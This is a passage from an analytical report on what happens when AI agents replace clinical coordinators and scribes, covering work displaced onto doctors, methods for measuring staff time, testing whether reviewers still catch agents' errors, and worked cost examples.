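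Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this argument to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They cite research in which experienced developers relied on shortcuts, such as trusting that an agent would follow its plan or assuming that code was correct because it had passed its tests. They also describe users who approve so many requests that they stop paying attention to them. Their article is a position paper and presents no new data.

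Lost knowledge also makes a time shortage worse. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a reviewer's skill is measured by how quickly further checking reduces the chance of a missed error. A less skilled reviewer has to spend longer on each case to reach the same standard, and an expert with four spare minutes an hour doesn't have that time.

The best-known field evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues. The 2025 study followed 19 experienced doctors at several centres that had begun to use AI to spot these growths. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards.

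The study is a reason to test for skill loss, but it doesn't establish that AI caused any. A fall of about a fifth would be alarming if the doctors really had lost skill, but critics have pointed out that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. The study also didn't report how long the doctors took to withdraw the instrument, which affects how many they detect. The average number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced growths didn't fall significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had become worse at looking.

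According to Margondai and colleagues, automation has left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose a failure and decide what to do next. A person supervising an AI agent needs these same skills.

Studies of calculator use, however, show that people can hand over part of a task without losing the ability to do the rest. Reviews of dozens of these classroom studies found that pupils who used calculators became better at arithmetic and problem solving. Older adults who use more technology also have a lower risk of cognitive impairment, but that finding has little bearing on whether a doctor can still spot a misfiled referral.

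Displaced work could help experts stay competent. A doctor who handles the agent's exceptions gets practice that approving its output doesn't provide. But the agent escalates the cases it classifies as difficult. Its most dangerous errors may be in cases it misclassifies as routine, and experts who handle only exceptions rarely see what a routine case should look like.

An organisation can also lose knowledge suddenly when an experienced secretary leaves, because the doctor who takes over the checking may never have known the registration rules. Getting that knowledge back can be slow, as some of the Danish hospitals found when they tried to hire secretaries again.

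The supply of future experts is a longer-term concern. Many people who supervise agents today learned their trade by doing the kind of work that agents now do. If employers hire fewer juniors, fewer people will have that experience in ten or twenty years.

So far there is little direct evidence of this. In the hypothetical cuts to British civil service teams, the AI model removed no senior posts, but Ledingham and colleagues linked AI to a fall in real vacancies at all levels. Margondai and colleagues conclude that a wider shift of human work towards checking and oversight is barely visible in labour-market data. Even if the worry is justified, we would expect little evidence in the first few years, because today's experienced staff are still at work.

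### The link that nobody has observed

None of the studies here observed coordination work crowding out oversight in the same people. Danish doctors took over their secretaries' recording, but they weren't supervising AI agents. Their region lost track of some patients' waiting times because of faulty entries and late software, not because doctors were too busy to check an agent's work. The software reviewers did check AI's work, but they were busy with more code to review and hadn't taken over a secretary's tasks.

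The gap matters because experts who take on extra work may cut back on something other than checking. Danish senior doctors reported seeing about a fifth fewer outpatients per hour, and American doctors finish their records at night. If a doctor checks the agent as carefully as before but treats four patients instead of five, oversight hasn't weakened, but fewer patients are treated.

Checking is nevertheless easy to give up. A patient who can't get an appointment will probably complain, but most unchecked referrals will turn out to have been correct.

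## How can the displaced work be measured?

An organisation that plans to replace intermediaries can find out whether their work moves to experts, and whether those experts then check the agent less well. To do so, it has to know how both groups spend their time before and after the change. Researchers mostly use four instruments to measure this, and each has gaps.

| Instrument | How it works | What it records well | What it misses |
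|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous observation | An observer follows one worker and notes every change of task | Conversations, phone calls, interruptions | Work at home, rare tasks, often the reason for a task |
| Random work sampling | Workers report what they are doing at random moments, or an observer notes it | How a large group divides its time | Short or rare tasks, the order of events |
| Event logs | The computer system time-stamps every action | Months of computer work, including nights | Anything away from the screen, reading without clicking |
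| Diaries | Workers write down their tasks and times | Work at home, the reason for a task | Tasks people forget, exact minutes |

Researchers combine measurement methods less often than they should. *Measurement of clinical documentation burden among physicians and nurses*, a review of research on the time clinicians spend on records, found only two studies that compared data from more than one method.

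### Observation, sampling and diaries

Henreid, Ioannides and colleagues (2026) combined direct observation with event logs in *Quantifying and Visualizing Emergency Physician Workflow*. In 2019 an observer followed 20 emergency doctors at a Los Angeles hospital for one shift each, recording every change of task on a tablet. The median doctor spent 34.1% of the shift at the computer, 15.9% talking to staff and 9.5% on the phone. An event log would not have identified the talking and phoning, which took up about a quarter of the shift. But the observer left when the doctors finished with their patients, and the logs showed that the median doctor then spent another 1.3 hours at the computer.

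Observers can also miss coordination work during the shift. To protect patients' privacy, the observer waited outside their rooms, and the researchers counted all the time a doctor spent inside as patient care. That would have included any call the doctor made there to another department about a lost referral.

Following one person all day is expensive. Work sampling covers more people and is less tedious for observers, but it is less accurate, according to *Labor Resource Use for Endoscopic Gastric Cancer Screening in Japanese Primary Care*. *Assessing the precision of a time-sampling-based study among GPs* (van Hassel, van der Velden and colleagues, 2017) describes a large example in which researchers texted 1,051 Dutch family doctors every three hours for a week to ask what they were doing.

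That made 56 messages per doctor, which gives only a rough estimate of any one doctor's hours, as *SMS text messaging to measure working time* acknowledges. If a doctor works 45 hours a week and the messages arrive at random, the estimate could easily be off by 20 hours in either direction. For an average over 100 doctors, the margin shrinks to about two hours. Spreading the messages evenly over the day, as the Dutch researchers did, narrows the margin somewhat. The messages also interrupt doctors, and some found the 7 a.m. ones about their plans for the day disruptive.

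Diaries are the cheapest way to measure displaced work, but the least reliable for recording how long it takes. *Electronic Health Record Time Allocation Among Primary Care Clinicians* notes that direct observation measures time more reliably than self-report. Diaries are still useful for learning why someone did a task. An observer can record that a doctor spent two minutes on the phone, but may not know that the doctor was chasing a result that a coordinator used to chase. A daily checklist can capture this with little effort if it lists a dozen of the coordinator's old tasks and the doctor ticks any they did that day. People remember whether they rebooked a patient much better than they remember how long it took.

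### Defining categories and checking observers

Every instrument requires someone to sort the work into categories, and those categories determine what the study can find. In *Age-related differences in working hours among male and female GPs*, the Dutch doctors could answer that they were not working, working directly with patients, working indirectly with patients, or doing other work as a family doctor. These answers are enough to count working hours but not to find displaced work, because a doctor reading a scan and a doctor hunting for a missing scan would both choose "indirectly".

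Henreid and colleagues put all computer tasks in one category, so coordination done on a computer can't be separated from other computer work. Event logs are more detailed, but Rotenstein and colleagues point out that they sort work by the screen a person is using. A doctor who opens a patient's record to find a phone number may generate the same entries as one who opens it to make a diagnosis.

A study of displaced work therefore needs categories based on purpose, such as rebooking a patient, finding a missing result, correcting a code, answering a colleague's question, checking the agent's output and repairing its mistakes. Each category needs a written definition with a clear start and end. The observers also need a rule for when someone does two things at once. In the study by Henreid and colleagues, the observer recorded whichever task seemed to have most of the doctor's attention, and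 switched when that changed.

To check that the definitions work, two observers should follow the same person for several sessions and record independently. The usual measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of minutes on which they agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each category. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

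Correcting for chance matters because displaced tasks are often short and rare. Suppose two observers each record 2% of the minutes as chasing results, but never the same minutes. They still agree that the other 96% were not spent chasing results. Kappa is about zero, which correctly shows that the category is unreliable. The study should calculate kappa for each important category as well as overall.

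Henreid and colleagues had only one observer, so they could not run this test, and they list this as a limitation. *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records* (Rule, Melnick and Apathy, 2022), a review of 102 studies, gives one example of the level of agreement researchers accept. Two of the reviewers independently classified ten of the papers and reached a kappa of 0.69. They considered that high, but still rewrote some of their definitions after discussing their differences.

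### How event logs count time

The hours calculated from an event log depend on how long a pause can last and still count as work. This probably explains much of the gap between the Wisconsin figures and Epic's. In the studies that Rule and colleagues reviewed, the limit ranged from five seconds to five minutes.

This is a particular problem when an AI agent arrives, because checking its work is mostly reading, and people click little while they read. A log with a five-second limit could miss most of the new checking, though it would have counted the typing that people did before the agent took it over. The agent would then appear to save more work than it did. The remedy is to observe some people while they check, choose a limit that fits what they do, and apply it to the data from both before and after the change.

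Of 58 studies that measured active time in electronic records, only 34 explained how they defined it, and only eight of all 102 studies reported any validation. Logs can be accurate about when things happen, though a doctor's login time doesn't show what the doctor did next. *Evaluating the Impact of a Point-of-Care Cardiometabolic Clinical Decision Support Tool* compared logs with an observer's notes for 101 patient visits, and the two typically differed by less than half a minute on events such as a patient's check-in or a doctor's login.

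To make studies comparable, Christine Sinsky and colleagues proposed seven standard measures in *Metrics for assessing physician activity using electronic health record log data*. They cover total time in the record, work outside work, time on notes, time on prescriptions, time on the inbox, teamwork on orders, and the undivided attention a patient gets during a visit. Most of the time measures use the same denominator, eight hours of scheduled patient care:

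EHR time per eight scheduled hours = 8 × (hours in the EHR / hours scheduled with patients)

A doctor who spends 90 hours a month in the EHR and has 120 hours of appointments scores 6 EHR hours per 8 hours of appointments. Dividing by appointment hours makes part-time and full-time doctors comparable, but it can mislead in a study of displaced work. If the doctor loses a coordinator and cuts appointments to 100 hours to make room for the extra work, the score rises 20%, to 7.2, even though the doctor still spends 90 hours in the EHR. The study should therefore report total EHR hours and appointment hours alongside the ratio.

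Melnick, Ong and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing physician EHR use with vendor derived data*, tried to calculate all seven measures for 573 doctors in two American health systems, one using Epic's software and the other Cerner's. They could calculate only five, because neither system separated prescriptions from other orders or had reliable enough start and end times for visits to measure undivided attention.

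Work outside work was among the five, but the researchers concluded that the large difference between the two health systems was probably an artefact of the definitions. If a doctor's last weekday appointment ends at 4 pm and the doctor then works on records until 6 pm, Epic's "time outside scheduled hours" counts 90 minutes, because it starts half an hour after the last appointment. Epic's "pajama time" starts at 5:30 pm and counts 30 minutes. Cerner's after-hours measure starts at 6 pm and counts none.

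Teamwork on orders, the share of a doctor's orders that someone else contributed to, may be the most useful standard measure for finding displaced work. If a clinic dismisses the people who prepared orders, this share should fall immediately. However, it covers only one kind of task.

In Rule and colleagues' review, every study that used the software companies' ready-made measures covered only doctors and senior clinicians such as nurse practitioners. Anyone who wants to know how long secretaries spend in the record will probably need the raw logs, which cover everyone but take far more effort to analyse.

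### Why logs alone are not enough

Much of an intermediary's work is done without a computer. A coordinator who knows that a surgeon is running late may tell the next patient, ask the ward to wait and find another room without typing anything. When the coordinator leaves, someone else takes over these conversations, and the log still doesn't record them.

Interruptions are even harder to find. Suppose a nurse stops a doctor, in the corridor or at the keyboard, to ask a question the coordinator used to answer. If the doctor is writing a note and talks for 40 seconds before typing again, a log with a one-minute inactivity limit counts those 40 seconds as time spent on the note, while a log with a five-second limit drops them. Neither log shows that anyone asked a question. Phone calls have much the same effect, and in Henreid and colleagues' study the median phone task lasted 1.1 minutes.

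An observer can count interruptions but can't tell how much they disrupted the work. For *Interruptions and multitasking in anaesthesia nursing*, researchers at a German hospital observed nurses during their shifts and gave them a short survey about the period they had just worked. Combining observation with a survey would also suit doctors who have lost a coordinator, since five brief questions in an hour may do more harm than the total time they take suggests.

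### Before anyone leaves

The study has to start with a list of what the intermediaries do, and shadowing them is the best way to make one. For each task, the observer should note what prompted it, who else was involved, how long it took and what would have happened if nobody had done it. The last point helps separate work that somebody must take over from work that can stop.

Shadowing alone will miss rare tasks. A week of shadowing has about a one-in-four chance of including a task that comes up once a month. Interviews, old emails and the questions colleagues ask while a coordinator is on holiday can reveal some of the tasks it misses.

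Coordinators who expect to lose their jobs may exaggerate their work or hide parts of it. *Using a Clinical Workflow Analysis to Enhance eHealth Implementation Planning* advises researchers to confirm with a clinic's leaders beforehand that observation will not affect anyone's employment. That promise is awkward when the employer may use the study to decide whether to abolish the job. The employer could instead have outsiders hold the data on individuals and release only totals, and could rule out dismissals until the study ends.

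The next step is to record a baseline for both support staff and the professionals they work with. *Understanding Nursing Workflow for Inpatient Education Delivery* offers a practical design, in which one observer followed a nurse while another followed a patient care technician, a lower-paid assistant, during the same two-hour blocks. If a clinic did this with a coordinator and a doctor, a question that passed between them would appear in both observers' records.

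Timing only the doctors would show how much extra work they took on, but not whether they took longer to do it than the coordinators had. The effort multiplier in the labour account requires a figure for each group, and the survey of Danish senior doctors had one only for the doctors.

The organisation also has to decide which period to use as the baseline. *Time Utilization Among Immunization Clinics Using an Electronic Immunization Registry (Part 2)* compared new ways of working with a transitional stage in which staff entered the same data twice, because that stage had lasted much longer than the government intended. The choice was reasonable, but double entry is slow, so almost any alternative looks good by comparison. An employer whose department is already short of coordinators faces the same difficulty, because a baseline measured during the shortage would include work that doctors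 had already taken on and would understate the total shift. Where old records allow it, the study should also report a comparison with the earlier, fully staffed period.

### Following the cases

After agents replace support staff, the work on one case may be spread over several departments. An agent might send a nurse a contradictory referral. The nurse asks a doctor, the doctor calls the referring clinic, and the billing office then has to correct a code. To each department, this would look like a few minutes of ordinary work. To add up those minutes, Canale proposes giving every case a permanent identifier and recording the work under separate codes for ordinary review, exceptions, correction, handovers and upkeep, so that nobody counts an hour twice.

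A case that comes back for correction should keep its number. If it gets a new one, the organisation's records will show two cases handled quickly instead of one that was handled badly and had to be corrected.

However, nobody will enter a case number for a question asked in a corridor, so some work will go untagged. The observers can estimate the untagged share, and the study can scale up the tagged hours to include it. If observers find that a fifth of the time doctors spend on exceptions goes untagged, then 80 tagged hours represent about 100 hours actually spent.

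### Introducing the agent in stages

If every department gets the agent on the same day, researchers cannot separate its effects from those of a flu season, a new billing rule or a software update. Canale recommends staged or randomised adoption where feasible. An organisation with six clinics could draw lots for the order, introduce the agent in one clinic every two months, and compare the clinics that have it with those still waiting. It could then estimate the agent's effect by difference-in-differences, as researchers did with GitHub Copilot.

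Drawing lots to decide which clinics switch first matters because managers tend to start with the best-run clinic or the keenest volunteers, where the results will probably be better than elsewhere. The clinics also have to be reasonably separate. If a coordinator from a clinic that is still waiting helps out in one that has already lost its coordinator, the comparison will understate the difference between them.

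Some organisations first run the agent alongside existing staff without acting on its decisions. This is a good way to find the agent's errors, but it can't show where the coordinators' work would go without them, because they are still doing all of it.

### Counting all the hours

As in the labour account, the count has to include the hours of suppliers and patients. Briefly asking a sample of patients how long they spent on forms and calls would give a rough figure. Canale insists that the study treat any hours a supplier won't disclose as missing, not as zero. If the missing hours could be large enough to change the answer, the study can't show whether total work fell.

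The number of cases may also change. Suppose a department used to spend 500 hours on 1,000 cases and now spends 400 hours on 800. Both fell by 20%, so the drop in hours could come entirely from the smaller caseload. Canale therefore asks for two figures, the actual hours and the hours that comparable output would need. The second figure scales the current hours to the old number of cases, except for upkeep, which doesn't change in proportion to cases. If 50 of the 400 hours are upkeep, the other 350 become 437.5 at the old volume. Adding back the upkeep gives 487.5 hours, a real saving of 2.5%.

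Finally, the study multiplies each group's hours by that group's hourly cost, including benefits. It should publish the hours as well as the total cost, since the hourly costs are easier to dispute. A reader who thinks a doctor's hour is worth $200 rather than $150 can then redo the calculation.

### Measuring oversight

The same study can measure whether people still check the agent's work properly. Three of the measures come from the system's records: the share of the agent's outputs that a person reviews, the time spent on each review (subject to the warning about idle limits), and how long escalated cases wait for a decision. For waiting times, the slowest tenth matters more than the average. If a decision is useful only within a certain time, the study should also report how many decisions came too late.

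All three can look good even when reviewers miss most of the errors. To find out how many they catch, somebody has to plant errors in a normal day's work and count the ones they find.

Suppose reviewers reject 6% of an agent's outputs, and in tests they catch 60% of planted errors and wrongly reject 2% of correct outputs. If e is the agent's true error rate, the rejected share should be 0.60e + 0.02(1 − e). Setting this equal to 0.06 gives an error rate of about 6.9%. Since reviewers miss 40% of these errors, about 2.8% of all outputs are wrong but approved. Without the planted errors, the organisation would know only the 6% rejection rate, which could come from careful reviewers checking a good agent or careless reviewers checking a bad one. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy (2026)* makes the broader point that one review per output generally can't establish how accurate the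 outputs are when nobody knows how reliable the reviewers are.

The test needs a fair number of planted errors. With 50 errors and a detection rate of 60%, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, and with 200 it is about 7. Planting 80 errors before the change and 80 after it would give the study about an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 60%, but the study would probably miss a fall to 75%.

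Planted errors should resemble the ones agents make. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had an AI model analyse 95 failed runs by groups of agents. The original error typically came about a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in most of those cases no agent acted on it. A good test for a reviewer would therefore be a case in which the agent's conclusion is well written and consistent, but contradicted by a document the agent read near the start. The referral marked "planned" with "acute" in the free text is one example.

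Some of the planted errors should go in cases the agent labels routine, because a reviewer who handles only escalations never sees those cases. The planted errors must stay rare, or reviewers will start looking for them. Someone has to remove each one before it affects a real patient, which is easiest if the case uses a fictitious patient.

The study also records how much displaced work each doctor does, so it can test whether the doctors who take on the most coordination work also show the largest fall in detection. That pattern would be the direct evidence that earlier research lacks. Ten doctors would be too few to show it convincingly, so this comparison needs several clinics.

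### How much review an agent needs

Before buying an agent, an organisation can estimate how much review it will require. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury after a scan. Each system gave an answer and a confidence level. Answers above a certain level were accepted, and the rest would go to a clinician.

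The researchers set the level for each system on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. They wanted the system and the clinicians together to be right in at least 76% of cases, with a statistical margin to allow for chance.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Cases a clinician must review | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Estimated accuracy with review | 82.8% | 85.6% |

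The two systems were almost equally accurate on their own, but one needed a third more review because its confidence was worse at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. A buyer who compared only accuracy would miss this difference. In a clinic with 1,000 such cases a month and five minutes per review, the gap of 9.6 percentage points would take eight more hours of a clinician's time each month, or $1,200 at $150 an hour.

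Another system, Gemini 3.1 Pro, used only five levels of confidence. No cut-off that let some cases skip review met the target, so a clinician would have had to check every case.

Chatrath and colleagues' result depends on their assumption that a clinician would get 90% of the reviewed cases right, because they did not have clinicians review the cases. From their figures, about 84% of the answers Claude Sonnet 5 would let through were right, compared with about 78% for GPT-5.4. If tired clinicians got only 70% of the reviewed cases right, overall accuracy would be about 80% with the first system and 75% with the second, which would miss the target. The organisation can replace the assumed 90% with its own figure by giving its reviewers cases with known answers, and should repeat the exercise whenever it changes the agent.

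### An invented clinic

An invented example shows how precise the measurements have to be. A clinic has ten doctors and three coordinators. The coordinators together work 450 hours a month at $30 an hour, which costs $13,500. The clinic replaces all three with an agent that costs $3,000 a month, so it expects to save $10,500 a month.

Afterwards, each doctor spends an extra 25 minutes a day, 20 days a month, on the coordinators' old work. Across all the doctors, that adds up to 83 hours a month, which cost $12,500 at $150 an hour. The clinic therefore loses $2,000 a month, even though total human hours have fallen by 81%. Each extra minute per doctor per day costs $500 a month, so the clinic would break even at 21 minutes.

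The true loss of time is only four minutes above the break-even point. If the study's margin of error is eight minutes either way, the clinic can't tell from the results whether it is making or losing money.

| Doctors' extra work per day | Cost of doctors' time per month | Result per month |
|---|---|---|
| 17 minutes | $8,500 | $2,000 gain |
| 21 minutes | $10,500 | Break-even |
| 25 minutes | $12,500 | $2,000 loss |
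| 33 minutes | $16,500 | $6,000 loss |

Work sampling estimates how doctors spend their time by asking them at random moments what they are doing. Suppose a clinic's ten doctors each spent an average of 10 minutes of an eight-hour day on coordination work before AI agents replaced the support staff, and now spend 35. To measure the difference to within eight minutes, the clinic needs about 1,200 random prompts before the replacement and the same number after it. At six prompts per doctor per day, each period would take 20 working days. Halving the margin to four minutes takes four times as many prompts, or about 80 working days in each period. The clinic would probably need more prompts than this, because one doctor's answers on the same day tend to resemble each other.

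That may be more than the clinic wants to spend on a decision worth $2,000 a month. It could use event logs, which record computer work every day at little extra cost, and keep the prompts or observers for the rest of the work. Or it could accept that the financial result is too close to call and decide based on what happens to patients, waiting times and errors.

### Common faults

The most damaging fault is having no baseline, because nobody can repair it later. The Capital Region's hospitals had this problem, and so did the American veterans' health service, which replaced its records system in some places. *Assessing Electronic Health Record (EHR) Use during a Major EHR Transition* used detailed logs of doctors' use of the new software, but no directly comparable figures were available from the old system. An employer that has already dismissed its coordinators can still compare those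 departments with others that kept theirs, but the departments may differ in many other ways.

Measuring too early is a nearly as common mistake. People are slow with any new system, so a study in the first month counts the time they spend learning it along with the lasting extra work. If the invented clinic's doctors lost 40 minutes a day in the first month and 15 by the sixth, the clinic would go from a loss of $9,500 a month to a gain of $3,000. The opposite mistake is to dismiss a lasting loss as a temporary dip, as Danish managers did. Measuring after one month, six months and a year would show whether the loss is temporary.

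People also behave differently when somebody is watching. A doctor may put off personal calls, and one who wants the coordinators back may do the coordinators' old tasks more visibly than usual. Observers can exclude data from the first session or two, while everyone gets used to them. Event logs offer a partial check because they record computer work whether or not an observer is present. If a doctor's computer work looks much the same on observed and unobserved days, the observer probably didn't change it, but this comparison can't show whether conversations changed.

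The last fault is to count freed time as money saved. Suppose an agent costs a clinic $3,000 a month and saves each of three coordinators 40 hours. At $30 an hour, that time is worth $3,600, but if all three keep their jobs, payroll stays the same and the clinic spends $3,000 more. Each coordinator works 150 hours a month, so the 120 hours saved would not free a post even if the clinic pooled the work. The time may still be valuable if the coordinators use it to shorten a waiting list, but then the study should measure the waiting list.

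Doctors' time needs the same treatment. If the invented clinic's doctors are on fixed salaries, its accounts show a saving of $10,500 a month but leave out the $12,500 of doctors' time lost. A study that values the coordinators' freed hours at their wage must also value the doctors' lost hours at the doctors' wage, and should list separately what the clinic has actually stopped paying.

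## Can the work be kept off experts?

If experts spend much of their day on work that support staff could do, giving them help should free some of that time. Doctors offer the best test, because many have worked with scribes, who write up consultations as they happen. In *Impact of scribes on emergency medicine doctors’ productivity and patient throughput*, Walker, Ben-Meir and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned scribes to some of the shifts of 88 doctors in five Australian emergency departments. These scribes also booked beds, tracked down specialists, chased delayed tests and made follow-up appointments, so their job overlapped with that of the Danish secretaries.

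Doctors saw 15.9% more patients an hour with a scribe, 1.31 instead of 1.13. Each patient therefore took about 46 minutes of a doctor's time instead of 53. The scribe also worked 46 minutes per patient, so the two together put in 73% more time per patient than a doctor working alone. Staff costs per patient still fell from about $115 to $111, based on the trial's estimated hourly costs of $129.81 for a doctor and $15.91 for a scribe, not counting the scribes' training. Patients also spent less time in the department, a median of 173 minutes instead of 192.

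The doctors knew when they had a scribe and could choose which patients to see, which may have affected the result. The trial didn't count unpaid overtime spent on notes, so it may have understated the benefit. Staff reported a safety incident involving a scribe in about one in 300 consultations, mostly patient mix-ups or wrongly ordered tests.

The trial is strong evidence that doctors do a lot of work that cheaper staff can take over, but weaker evidence that such staff used to do it.

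### Small amounts of help

A little help may not save an expert any time. HealthDay's *Team-Based Documentation Can Increase Visit Volume, Cut Documentation Time* (2024) describes a study that compared 1,024 American doctors who began sharing their note-writing with colleagues with 17,241 who did not. On average, the first group spent 23.3 fewer minutes a week on notes and saw 2.5 more patients. But only doctors whose colleagues wrote more than 40% of the text saved time. They saved 53.9 minutes a week, rising to 72.2 after the first 20 weeks.

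Orders for tests and medicines follow a similar pattern. *The Impact of Team‐Based Ordering Workflows on Ambulatory Physician EHR Time* (Apathy, Yan and Holmgren, 2025) followed 115 doctors whose colleagues started to prepare orders for them to sign. The doctors saved no significant time per visit, either on orders or in the EHR as a whole. But their colleagues contributed to only 17.3% of orders, and in national data doctors spent less time on orders only when that share reached at least 25%. Doctors may gain little when a colleague fills in a small part of an order, because they still have to open the record, read the order and sign it.

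These doctors also placed 26.8% more orders per visit, which may have used up any time they saved. They saw 22.3% more patients a week, but Apathy and colleagues doubt that help with orders alone could explain such a large increase. The clinics may have hired more staff or reorganised in other ways at the same time. Order entry had looked like the clearest American case of displaced work, so the lack of a time saving slightly weakens that part of the argument.

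Remote scribes seem to help more, though the evidence is weaker. Rotenstein, Melnick and colleagues (2024), in *Virtual Scribes and Physician Time Spent on Electronic Health Records*, found that 144 doctors spent 5.6 fewer minutes in the EHR per appointment after they started using a remote scribe. Only 1.3 of those minutes were saved on writing notes. The study had no comparison group, so something else may have caused much of the remaining reduction.

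### When software takes the notes

AI scribes record a consultation and draft the note, which the doctor then checks. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which 238 doctors in 14 specialties received one of two AI scribes or neither for two months. Doctors with Nabla cut their time on notes by 9.5% relative to doctors without a scribe. Those with Microsoft's DAX Copilot cut theirs by 1.7%, which could easily be chance. Doctors used the scribes in only about 30% of visits, so the saving in those visits may have been considerably larger. Doctors also reported that the drafts "occasionally" contained clinically significant inaccuracies.

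A trial at the University of Wisconsin randomised the date on which 66 clinicians got an AI scribe. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* reports that they spent about 22 fewer minutes a day on notes with the scribe. Afshar and Baumann (2026), in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, report that when they left out extreme values, the saving was still about 20 minutes, but the fall in work outside normal hours was about 11 minutes and no longer statistically significant. A third trial, in 2026, compared two AI scribes in an emergency department, but only 18 doctors completed it.

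The largest study, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026), is observational. It compared 1,809 clinicians who received an AI scribe at five American academic centres with 6,772 who did not. For every eight hours of scheduled appointments, clinicians with the scribe saved 16.0 minutes on notes but only 13.4 minutes in the electronic health record overall. Those who used it in at least half of their visits saved 27.3 minutes on notes and 21.3 minutes overall. Most clinicians had chosen whether to take part, so keen users may have had more to gain.

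Clinicians can overestimate these savings. In the pilot in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, event logs showed that frequent users saved 13.6 minutes a day on notes, or a little over an hour in a five-day week. Yet most participants believed they were saving hours a week, even counting only time outside clinic. A meta-analysis, *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, rates the evidence that AI scribes save documentation time as low-certainty, and the margin of error includes no effect. The tools in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well write drafts that need less correction.

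Most of this research compares doctors who have an AI scribe with doctors who mainly write their own notes. An employer that already has human scribes needs to know how AI scribes compare with them. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* summarises a pilot by Morey and colleagues that covered 710 patients in one emergency department. Doctors spent 4.3 minutes on an adult patient's note with an AI scribe and 1.8 minutes with a human one. The pilot was small and not randomised, but it is the most direct measurement here of work moving from support staff to experts when AI takes over the support role.

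Replacing human scribes with software could still save money despite those 2.5 extra minutes. At the Australian trial's rates, the extra time costs about $5.40 per patient, while the human scribe cost about $12. But the scribes in that trial also found beds and specialists. If the doctor had to spend another three minutes per patient making phone calls to do this, the saving would disappear, even before the employer paid for the software.

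### Drafted replies to patients

AI can also draft answers to messages patients send through online portals. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* compares the time clinicians took with and without a draft.

| Median seconds per message | Started from a blank reply | Kept at least 10% of the draft | Discarded nearly all of the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading before acting | 34 | 53 | 54 |
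| Writing | 88 | 74 | 100 |
| Total | 157 | 153 | 171 |

Clinicians who used the draft spent 14 fewer seconds writing but 19 more seconds reading, and the total time did not differ significantly. Getting a draft and discarding it seems to have been worse than getting none. However, clinicians chose when to use a draft, and the messages they used drafts for may have been easier to answer anyway.

An earlier study with a comparison group, *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, covers 10,679 replies by 122 doctors. Median reading time rose from 26 to 31 seconds for the 25 doctors who got access to drafts, and from 21 to 22 seconds for those who didn't. Writing time for the doctors with access fell from 70 to 60 seconds, then rose to 65. A later review, *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*,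 reports the outcome as longer reading time, no change in writing time and longer replies.

*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found that, in live trials elsewhere, few clinicians used the drafts, nearly all who did had to edit them, and time savings were inconsistent. Much of this research used GPT-4, which is now several generations old. A better model should reduce the editing, but a doctor who signs a reply still has to read both the patient's message and the draft. The doctor would save much more time if the agent sent questions about appointments to a secretary.

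### Where the time went

Doctors mostly saw more patients. The Australian doctors did so during the same shifts, and the American doctors who shared their note-writing fitted in more visits even when they saved no time on notes. Clinicians with AI scribes added about half a visit a week, or 15 minutes if a visit takes half an hour. A clinician with 14 hours of appointments a week would save about 23 minutes in the EHR, so the extra visits could take up more than half of the time saved.

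Rotenstein and colleagues did not measure what clinicians did with the rest. Notes took 16.0 fewer minutes but total EHR time fell by only 13.4, so some of the time may have gone to reading records, checking drafts or answering messages. Evening and weekend work did not fall significantly. But in *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, 263 clinicians surveyed before and after 30 days with an AI scribe reported less after-hours documentation and more attention to their patients. That study had no comparison group, and the clinicians may have overestimated their savings, as those in the 13.6-minute pilot did.

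An employer should therefore check the logs before it counts on the time returned to doctors for anything else. Doctors also won't automatically spend that time checking an agent's work. If the employer wants them to, it will probably have to reserve the time in their schedules, or it will go to seeing more patients.

### Keeping some coordinators

An employer can keep a smaller team of coordinators to receive the agent's exceptions and pass on only those that need an expert's judgement. This saves less on wages. The invented clinic lost $2,000 a month by replacing all three coordinators, because its ten doctors each spent 25 extra minutes a day on work the coordinators used to do. Keeping one coordinator would cost $4,500 a month and cut the expected saving from $10,500 to $6,000. If that coordinator reduced each doctor's extra work to five minutes a day, the clinic would save $3,500 a month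 overall.

The post would pay for itself if the coordinator saved each doctor nine minutes a day. That is 30 hours of doctors' time a month for 150 hours of the coordinator's. The coordinator can therefore take much longer than a doctor over the same work and still cost less.

A Massachusetts health system has tried something similar with notes. AI drafted each note, and a remote human scribe reviewed it, finalised it and put it into the EHR (I.M. Matters, 2025). The study covered 181 primary care clinicians. *For the record* reports that clinicians who adopted the system did 12.1% more work as measured by billing units, while their after-hours documentation rose at first and then fell. More detailed notes can raise billing units even when doctors see no more patients, so the gain in care may be smaller.

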